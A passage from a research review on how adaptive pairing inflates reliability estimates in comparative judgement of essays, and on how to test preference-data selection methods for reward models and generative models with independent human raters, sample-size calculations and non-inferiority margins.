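Benton and Gallacher also estimated that adaptive judging took examiners about 25 minutes per essay, while conventional marking took about seven. After they adjusted the conventional marks for each examiner's severity, a single mark predicted the pupils' other results about as well as the adaptive scale did.

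Another 17 examiners had marked all 150 essays conventionally, and their average marks correlated at 0.80 with the random scale. Benton and Gallacher calculate that a scale with a reliability of 0.72 could correlate at most at about 0.85, even with perfectly reliable marks of the same skill. The random scale's SSR was therefore a reasonable guide to how well it would agree with other examiners.

### When a second team repeats the judging

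Bramley had also suggested having two teams judge the same work and comparing their rankings. Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive system, did this with essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The SSR was 0.95, but Kimbell reports that the two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics that used the same algorithm, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the SSR of about 0.9.

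Besides inflation, the low correlation could reflect a difference in what the two teams valued in the essays, which were on the theory of knowledge. If one team consistently preferred original arguments and the other preferred careful ones, each could produce a reliable scale that disagreed with the other's. Having two more teams judge random pairs would help separate the explanations, because a difference in standards would also lower the correlation between those teams.

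An organiser who plans to grade pupils using one team's ranking needs to know about both problems. The SSR can't reveal a difference between teams, because a preference shared by all the judges who supplied the data looks like a real difference between essays.

### The developers' changes

The low correlation and Bramley's criticism led Digital Assess to investigate its algorithm. Kimbell describes the resulting report, which Rangel-Smith and Lynch presented in 2018. They simulated 100 pieces of work over 40 rounds, repeating each condition 40 times. They confirmed that adaptive pairing inflated the SSR, especially in the first ten rounds and when judges struggled to tell the pieces apart. But when the estimates were widely spread, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

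Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended pairing pieces of work at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, instead of about 0.67. They also advised against trusting the SSR before round 15 with a gap of 1.5, or before round 12 with a gap of 2.5. Kimbell discussed the changes with Bramley in 2020. Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds should then remove the inflation, if the work had a realistic standard deviation of about 1.9 logits. But Bramley asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using, since random pairing would give a secure result with somewhat more judging.

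A rough calculation suggests that little of the benefit would remain. The information in a comparison, measured as before by p(1 − p), is 0.149 for a true difference of 1.5 logits. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, random pairs average about 0.125, so an adaptive comparison would give only about a fifth more information. For a true difference of 2.5 logits, it would give 0.070, which is less than the random-pair average. True differences would often be smaller than the estimated ones, particularly in early rounds, so this calculation may understate the benefit.

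How much adaptive pairing reduces the judging needed depends heavily on how much the quality of the work really varies. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a perfectly matched pair provides 1.7 times as much information as an average random pair. With a standard deviation of 4.65, as estimated in Vitello and Bramley's adaptive study, it would provide more than four times as much. An organiser who took that estimate at face value would overestimate both the reliability of the scale and the reduction in judging.

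The minimum number of rounds could also be too low for some assessments. Bramley's agreement to 15 rounds was based on a standard deviation of 1.9, but when Hamilton and Tawn combined all the comparisons from Vitello and Bramley's study, the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5, depending on the estimation method. The simulations showed more inflation when the spread was smaller.

RM Education later bought the algorithm and, according to Kimbell, adopted the recommendations in its product RM Compare. *Adaptivity*, a page on the vendor's website, says that most RM Compare sessions need about 10 to 12 rounds for very high confidence, and that organisers can stop at a chosen reliability. Ten to 12 rounds is at or below the minimum that Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended before relying on the SSR. Stopping as soon as the SSR reaches a target adds a further bias, because judging is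 more likely to end when the SSR happens to be too high.

*Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) studied a rule that stops judging when the standard errors are small enough, with thresholds from 0.40 down to 0.30 logits. The decision to stop no longer depends directly on the stretched spread, but the rule still assumes that the model's standard errors are correct. It can also require a lot of judging, since an essay would need about 44 comparisons to reach a standard error of 0.30 even if every pair were perfectly matched.

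### Correcting the estimates instead of the pairing

Hamilton and Tawn argue that assessors should keep the more efficient pairing and correct the estimates. They note that concerns about inflation led No More Marking, the largest comparative judgment platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. They propose applying the resampling correction described earlier to estimates already fitted with a penalty on extreme values.

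They tried four such penalties on the judgments from Vitello and Bramley's study. Without a penalty, the adaptive estimates had a standard deviation of 4.60. The penalty most common in comparative judgment reduced it only to 3.76. The α-adjustment, which had worked best in their simulations, reduced it to 1.91 at its normal strength and 1.43 at a higher strength, in line with the combined data. But the higher strength seemed to compress the random study's estimates too much, so the right setting depends on how the pairs were chosen.

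For the 20 essays with the most judgments, Hamilton and Tawn used estimates from the combined data as the best available approximation to the truth. The α-adjustment brought the adaptive estimates closest to them. This check is partly circular, because about a third of the 45 judgments per essay came from the adaptive study itself. They couldn't test the resampling correction on these data because it requires rerunning the rule that chose the pairs, and the details of that rule weren't available.

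Correcting the scale can make the reliability figure more realistic without making the ranking more accurate. Shrinking all the estimates towards the middle by the same proportion doesn't change the order of the essays, so it wouldn't change Benton and Gallacher's rank correlations. Corrections that move some essays more than others could improve the order, but a smaller spread alone isn't evidence that they do.

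Whether adaptive pairing produces better rankings is less certain than Hamilton and Tawn assume. In *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020) simulated an algorithm that accounts for the uncertainty of its estimates when choosing pairs. With the same number of comparisons, it produced smaller standard errors than random pairing, but the rank-order accuracy and true reliability were similar, so a researcher who looked only at the standard errors would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm saved work.

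De Vrindt and colleagues tried to prevent the problem at the start, when the program has few results and luck has the most influence. Their method first pairs essays with similar text, then gradually gives more weight to the quality estimates. Text similarity doesn't depend on which essays won earlier comparisons, so a lucky win can't affect the first pairings. In simulations, the method needed fewer judgments to produce accurate estimates and inflated the SSR less than existing adaptive methods.

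### Checking one half of the judges against the other

Instead of recruiting a second team, researchers can more cheaply split the existing judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's comparisons and correlate the scales. Verhavert's *Scale Separation Reliability* (2018) did this for 26 assessments and found that the SSR was a good measure of agreement between the halves. The results were more mixed on whether the SSR also measured agreement with the true order.

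Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined both kinds of reliability in 101 datasets from several disciplines. They concluded that researchers can use the SSR in place of agreement between judges if they require 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. They also found that ten comparisons per item were generally enough. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41 because its simulations suggest that about that many are needed for the SSR to measure a scale's accuracy reliably, although the scale itself may be accurate after fewer.

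Neither guideline settles the dispute about adaptive pairing. The simulations behind the figure of 41 used random pairs, and the study recommends the SSR only when no adaptive algorithm chose the pairs, the judges share the same standard and the true variance is at least 1. Kinnear and colleagues offer a general guideline for comparative judgment but do not test adaptive pairing against random pairing. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* nevertheless applies their findings to the vendor's adaptive product and describes them as good news for users.

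Splitting the judges of an adaptive session into two groups wouldn't necessarily reveal the inflation, because luck in one group can affect the results of the other. Suppose an average essay is lucky with the first group. The program raises its rating and pairs it with highly rated essays for both groups to judge. Those opponents will tend to rank highly on the second group's scale too, because that group's judgments contributed to their overall ratings. If the essay wins half of these comparisons, the second group's scale will also place it too high.

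The two International Baccalaureate teams avoided this problem because each took part in a separate session. An organiser could also choose some pairs at random in advance and leave the comparisons of those pairs out when choosing the others. In Vitello and Bramley's study, the comparisons that revealed the stretch added only about 16% to the adaptive judging.

### From fixed essays to new answers

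The warning about reliability also applies to active querying of preference data. If earlier labels determine which pairs people see next, chance may inflate a measure of certainty calculated from those labels. Smaller standard errors, closer agreement within an ensemble and larger reward margins can all make a selection method look successful even if it doesn't predict people's preferences any better. The Nectar results of Kveton and colleagues were a milder case of this problem.

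A stretched scale could also affect a language model directly. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Even if an overconfident reward model ranked every response correctly, it would therefore push the language model further from the reference model than the evidence justifies.

The size of the inflation in exam marking is harder to generalize to reward models. Each essay has its own parameter and takes part in perhaps 15 comparisons, so a few lucky wins can change that parameter a lot. A reward model shares its parameters across all responses. One mistaken label may have little effect if labels on similar responses contradict it, but a mistake that does change the model can affect responses that nobody compared.

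Exam marking and reward modelling also use the scale for different purposes. An exam board needs to rank a fixed set of essays, so further judgments of those essays directly test the ranking it needs. A reward model has to score answers to new prompts, including answers written by a language model that has learned from its scores. It could reproduce people's ranking of every response in the pool and still score those new answers badly, for example if the pool contained no confident answers with invented facts.

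## Studies in which new raters compare the trained models

The most direct test of a selection method is to train one model on the selected pairs and others on random or full data, then ask people who took no part in the labelling which outputs they prefer. Ten searches of arXiv, covering language models, image generation, robots and summarisation, turned up only one sizeable study that compares selected with full human preference data in this way, and it concerns images. The searches didn't include the wider web, medical databases or news, so there may be others.

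### Selected against full data in image generation

In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) selected training data from Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of about 850,000 human choices between two generated images. Their method, FiFA, scores each pair by its reward margin, a language model's rating of the prompt, and how much the prompt differs from others. The reward margin comes from PickScore, a reward model trained on the same dataset. They used DPO to train SDXL, an open image generator, on the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 0.6% of the data.

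The human test used 400 prompts drawn at random from a separate benchmark. Each of 24 paid raters judged 50 prompts, so three people saw each pair of images. The two models' images appeared on random sides, and raters could mark a tie. Overall, raters preferred the FiFA model's image 54.8% of the time and the full-data model's 37.0% of the time.

Yang and colleagues give no confidence interval for this lead of 17.8 points. If all 1,200 judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 12 to 23 points. If the three raters of each prompt always agreed, there would effectively be only 400 judgments, and the interval would run from about 9 to 27 points. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead.

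The automatic scores favoured the same model, but only just:

| Measure, on the same benchmark | Before preference training | Full data | FiFA's 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.71 | 23.10 | 23.17 |
| HPSv2 reward model | 27.63 | 28.09 | 28.18 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.94 |
| Share of human judgments in its favour | not tested | 37.0% | 54.8% |

Training on the full data raised PickScore by 0.39, and FiFA added only another 0.07. From these scores alone, a researcher would probably have called the two methods tied.

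It is less clear that selection caused the human preference. Yang and colleagues used a publicly released full-data SDXL model instead of training their own, so the two models may differ in training settings as well as data. Raters also never saw images from a model trained on 5,000 random pairs. A random subset did worse than FiFA in automatic tests, mainly on a smaller image model. But those tests were scored by PickScore or another reward model, ImageReward, and in each case FiFA had used the same reward model to help choose its data. Because PickScore was trained on the whole dataset, FiFA reduces computing time (18 GPU-hours instead of 1,760 for SDXL) but doesn't reduce the labelling needed.

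The survey left out harmful content, which three of the researchers checked separately by labelling 200 images for each of three neutral prompts, such as "a woman standing". Training on the full data made harmful images, mostly sexual ones, at least 30% more common on every prompt, while the FiFA model produced fewer than the model did before preference training. The labellers were not independent, but a developer might care more about this result than about the overall win rate.

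### The nearest evidence for language models

*Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) reports a similar test of models trained on example answers instead of preference pairs. It compares a Llama-2 model trained on a selected 5% of a dataset with one trained on all of it. Ten students wrote their own instructions and compared the two models' answers without knowing which model produced which. They preferred the 5% model 58 times and the full-data model 50 times, with 42 ties.

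The paper presents this as further validation of the method's "superior performance", because the 5% model was better or equal in 66.2% of cases. But the full-data model was also better or equal in 61%. Among the 108 comparisons with a winner, the 5% model won 53.7%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%, so either model could be clearly better. The students didn't see answers from a model trained on a random 5%.

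*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) drops a preference pair if a reward model rates the preferred response below one that the language model can currently write. The paper includes a small human evaluation, but its main evidence comes from GPT-4o and from the reward model that labelled the training pairs. On helpfulness, GPT-4o preferred the filtered model's answers to the starting model's 62.8% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the model trained with DPO on all the pairs. The paper infers from GPT-4o's judgments that people would also see an improvement.

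*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter assistants with identical settings, each from about 44,000 human comparisons. The first assistant used only comparisons from the original collection. The second used equal parts of comparisons from that collection, comparisons of responses that a reward model had picked from several candidates, and comparisons that included responses from more recently trained assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

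This is good evidence that the choice of pairs to label can affect what people think of the finished model. But the researchers changed where the responses came from and didn't test a rule for choosing among pairs in one pool. The crowdworkers' ratings of assistants trained on the newer data also didn't match the reward models' predictions.

Studies of active querying for language models have mostly relied on AI judges. Lin and colleagues reason that higher scores from a reward model trained on human preferences should indicate better alignment with those preferences. Melikidze and colleagues more cautiously describe their AI judge as a way to run controlled comparisons at scale, not as a full replacement for people. Liu and colleagues did ask people, but only to check labels. When an older Skywork reward model filtered the data, people agreed with 69% of the labels it kept. Such a check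 can expose a bad filter, but it doesn't measure whether people prefer the answers of the model trained on the filtered data.

### Robots taught by the people who judge them

Tests with people are more common in robotics, where a robot may learn a person's preferences from a few dozen answers. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) has the best comparison with random choice. In one task, 24 people ranked clips of a simulated lunar lander, and in the other, 13 pairs of people ranked clips of a robot placing a banana on a shelf. Each person or pair ranked 15 sets of six clips that the program had chosen as most informative and 15 random sets, in mixed order. They then ranked 10 more random sets, which the researchers used only to test how well the learned rewards predicted people's rankings.

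With human annotators, active querying matched the final score of random querying using about 35% fewer queries for the lander and 10% fewer for the robot. In simulation, the savings had been 35% and 25%. The advantage across the whole learning curve was statistically significant in both human studies.

Zhou and Biyik suspected that their active methods lost their advantage with crowd-sourced labels because the workers had different preferences. The lander and robot studies allowed for such differences by fitting two reward functions at once, so their success is consistent with that explanation. The final rankings were new and independent of the selection, but they came from the people who had taught the system. They were used to test predictions rather than the robot's behaviour.

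In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), 15 people answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by an older rule called volume removal, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They then compared the two learned behaviours and significantly preferred the one learned through information gain on both a driving task and a tossing task. Nobody judged a behaviour learned from random questions, and volume removal is a weak baseline because it did worse than random choice in the simulations for *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*.

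Other robot studies leave the same gap. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) compared its methods with random choice only in simulation, using annotators who never made mistakes. Ten people then answered 150 questions for each of two tasks, but this test included only one selection rule, which was not the one that had done best overall in simulation. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) compared two active rules in person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) told participants which goal to teach, so its score measured how well the robot recovered that goal, not whether participants liked the result.

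*Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019) compared summaries from two systems, APRIL and SPPI, that had each learned from ten preference queries. Seven people preferred APRIL's summaries in 50%, 82% and 75% of comparisons on three topics, and a simulated user preferred them in 40%, 75% and 60%. The human and simulated results have a correlation of 0.97, which isn't statistically significant with only three topics. The systems also used different training methods, so selection may not explain the difference between them. The seven judges had also taught APRIL, while two other people had taught SPPI.

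### How closely simulated raters reproduced human rankings

Few studies use new raters, so it would help to know whether simulated raters would have reached the same conclusions. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) is the best-known early test of this. It built 13 simulated annotators by prompting OpenAI models in different ways, and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency. It trained language models on the simulated labels by several methods and had simulated annotators score the results, then repeated the process for some of the methods with 16 crowdworkers as both labellers and judges. Each score was a win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

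The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the outside models that the researchers hadn't trained. They differed in only two places:

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Trained on all 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, limited to short answers | 61.4% | 52.9% |

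In the first disagreement, crowdworkers preferred a model trained on part of a dataset, while the simulated annotators preferred the one trained on the full dataset. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so neither ranking is certain. But the high correlation between human and simulated judgments comes from systems whose human win rates range from 6.5% to 69.8%, so it doesn't show that a simulation can correctly rank two models a few points apart.

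A judge that agrees well with people can still misjudge a method. A single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three human labels about as often as another person did (65% and 66%), but its labels were much more consistent than people's. When GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the scores, optimizing a model further for reward kept improving its win rate, whereas the win rate eventually fell when people supplied them. GPT-4 also rated picking the best of 1,024 responses well above PPO, but people preferred PPO.

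### Designing a sound test

A study of a selection method needs at least three models: one trained on the selected pairs, one on an equal number of random pairs and one on the full data. Comparing the first two shows whether the selection rule helps, and comparing the first with the third shows whether the smaller dataset is enough. Researchers should tune each model with comparable effort, so that the full-data model doesn't lose merely because it trained for too long.

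The test prompts should be a random sample of what users ask, drawn independently of the data selection. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) proposes saving raters' time by prioritizing prompts on which two models' answers differ most, which reduces ties. This is a good way to find out which model is better, but it can exaggerate the difference. Suppose two models write nearly the same answer to 60% of prompts, and one wins 60% of comparisons on the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 60% = 54%, but a test on only the prompts where the answers differ would give 60%.

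The raters should not have labelled the training data. If they did, a model can score well by learning their particular habits. A robot that serves one person is an exception, because it is meant to learn that person's preferences. Raters also shouldn't know which model produced which output, and the side on which each model's output appears should be random.

### How many comparisons are enough

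Suppose one model's true win rate over another is p. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% at the two-sided 5% level, the number of independent comparisons has to be about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number:

| True win rate, ignoring ties | Comparisons with a winner | Total comparisons if 28% are ties |
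|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 270 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,090 |
| 53% | 2,180 | 3,030 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 27,300 |

In the student study, 28% of comparisons were ties. Dropping ties or counting each as half a win gives almost the same statistical test but different win rates. With 28% ties, a win rate of 55% with ties dropped becomes 53.6% when each tie counts as half a win. Counting ties as successes for one side, as in the 66.2% figure above, makes that side appear to win even when the two sides are evenly matched.

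Comparisons by the same rater are not independent, because some people consistently like one model's style. If raters' personal win rates for a model vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two verdicts from the same rater have a correlation of about 0.1² / 0.25 = 0.04. If each rater gives m verdicts, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × 0.04. Detecting a 55% win rate would take about 780 comparisons if verdicts were independent, but it takes about 2,300 with 50 verdicts per rater and about 1,060 with 10. It is therefore better to recruit more raters and collect fewer verdicts from each.

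Reusing prompts has a similar effect. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) describes a fairly typical image study, with 1,500 judgments on only 100 prompts. Unless the researcher wants to study disagreement, a new prompt usually adds more information than another judgment on an old one. If raters' judgments of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, and raters varied as assumed above, the interval for Yang and colleagues' result would widen to about 7 to 28 points, still in favor of the FiFA model.

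Training results also vary by chance, and adding raters to a comparison of two finished models cannot remove that variation. Suppose the win rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across pairs of training runs. With 2,180 independent verdicts on one pair, the standard error for the method is about 3.2 points, and little of it comes from the raters. Spreading the same verdicts over five pairs reduces it to 1.7 points. That is still too large to detect a 53% win rate reliably, so a study of such a small effect needs more runs as well as more raters.

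The researcher should fix the number of comparisons, the main question, the treatment of ties and the rules for excluding raters before seeing any results. Checking the data five times as it comes in, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

Frick and colleagues used nearly this design to compare reward models, and a selection study could copy much of it. They changed only the reward model, hid model names until after each vote, and collected votes from ordinary users over six days. Each pair of models received only about 190 votes, but combining all the votes in one Bradley–Terry model narrowed the 95% interval for a model's rating to about 10 points either side. A gap of 10 rating points corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%. But they trained only one model with each reward model, so the intervals leave out variation between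 training runs.

### What "matches full data" requires

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good, because a small enough study will almost never detect a difference. Suppose a subset model's true win rate against the full-data model is 45%. A study with 100 comparisons would miss this difference more than 80% of the time, and the subset might then be reported as matching the full data.

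To support that claim, the researcher has to set a non-inferiority margin beforehand, which is how much worse the subset model may be. With a margin of 3 points, the subset model passes only if the whole 95% interval for its win rate lies above 47%. If the two models are equally good, the subset model needs about 2,180 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of passing, or about 785 with a margin of 5 points. It needs more if it is slightly worse but still within the margin.

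The student study shows why the rules for handling ties and rater variation must be set in advance. If ties count as half, the 5% model's win rate is 52.7%, with an interval of about 46% to 59%, and it passes the test if the allowed margin is 5 points. If ties are left out, the interval starts at 44% and the model fails. Because ten students supplied all the verdicts, variation between raters also matters, and if we allow for the amount assumed earlier, the model fails even with ties counted as half.

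The margin should also be small compared with the improvement from preference training. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the best trained model to the starting model only about 55% of the time. With a 6-point margin, the starting model itself would count as matching the best one, given enough votes. Even with a 3-point margin, a model could lose more than half of the improvement and still count as matching.

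### Objections to using new raters

Cost is the usual objection to using new raters, but 2,180 verdicts would cost roughly $650 at the rates paid in two studies. The *AlpacaFarm* researchers paid $242 for verdicts on 805 instructions, and Yang and colleagues paid 24 raters $360 for 1,200 judgments, which is about 30 cents a verdict in both cases. Muldrew and colleagues tested nine training runs on 1,024 prompts each for every combination of method and label budget. At 30 cents a verdict, that would cost about $2,800 per combination, but about 240 prompts per run would provide 2,180 verdicts. Cost is a stronger objection for difficult material. If raters need 10 to 15 minutes for each pair, as the guidelines for the research reports described earlier suggest, 2,180 verdicts would take 360 to 545 hours and cost about $7,600 to $11,400 at the *AlpacaFarm* rate of $21 an hour.

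Using an AI judge alongside people can reduce the number of human verdicts needed, but the reduction may be small. The judge scores a very large number of outputs, people score a random sample of them, and the researcher uses the sample to remove the bias from the judge's average. The reduction depends on how well the judge predicts individual human verdicts. If it agrees with people 65% of the time and both choose each side about equally often, the correlation is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, and the number of human verdicts needed falls by only 0.3², or 9%.

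Another objection is that raters disagree. The agreement rate in *AlpacaFarm* was 66%, so a single verdict is weak evidence about one answer, and, as with held-out labels, disagreement limits how well any model can predict verdicts. But a win rate is an average, so more comparisons make it more precise. If groups of raters have different tastes, researchers can report a win rate for each group. Screening raters for agreement is riskier. *AlpacaFarm* kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time, so its results partly reflect the researchers' taste.

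A more serious concern is that people reward length and polish. Crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer answers, which probably helps explain why they ranked a 7-billion-parameter model above ChatGPT, whose answers had to stay under 1,000 characters. One remedy is to ask raters about separate qualities, as Yang and colleagues did with appearance and fit to the prompt. FiFA led by 17 points on appearance and 15 on fit, so appearance alone doesn't explain its win. Frick and colleagues also calculated ratings that adjust statistically for style. This can overcorrect if answers are longer because they contain more useful information. For factual questions, giving raters the time and tools to check the answers is a more direct remedy.

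Finally, the raters change. A website's visitors this year may want different things from last year's, and, as the comparison of experts with crowdworkers showed, two groups can disagree strongly about the same texts. Win rates from different studies therefore can't be safely compared. This is much less of a problem within a study, where the same people judge the selected, random and full-data models over the same few days. If researchers publish their prompts and outputs, others can repeat the test later with different raters without retraining the models.
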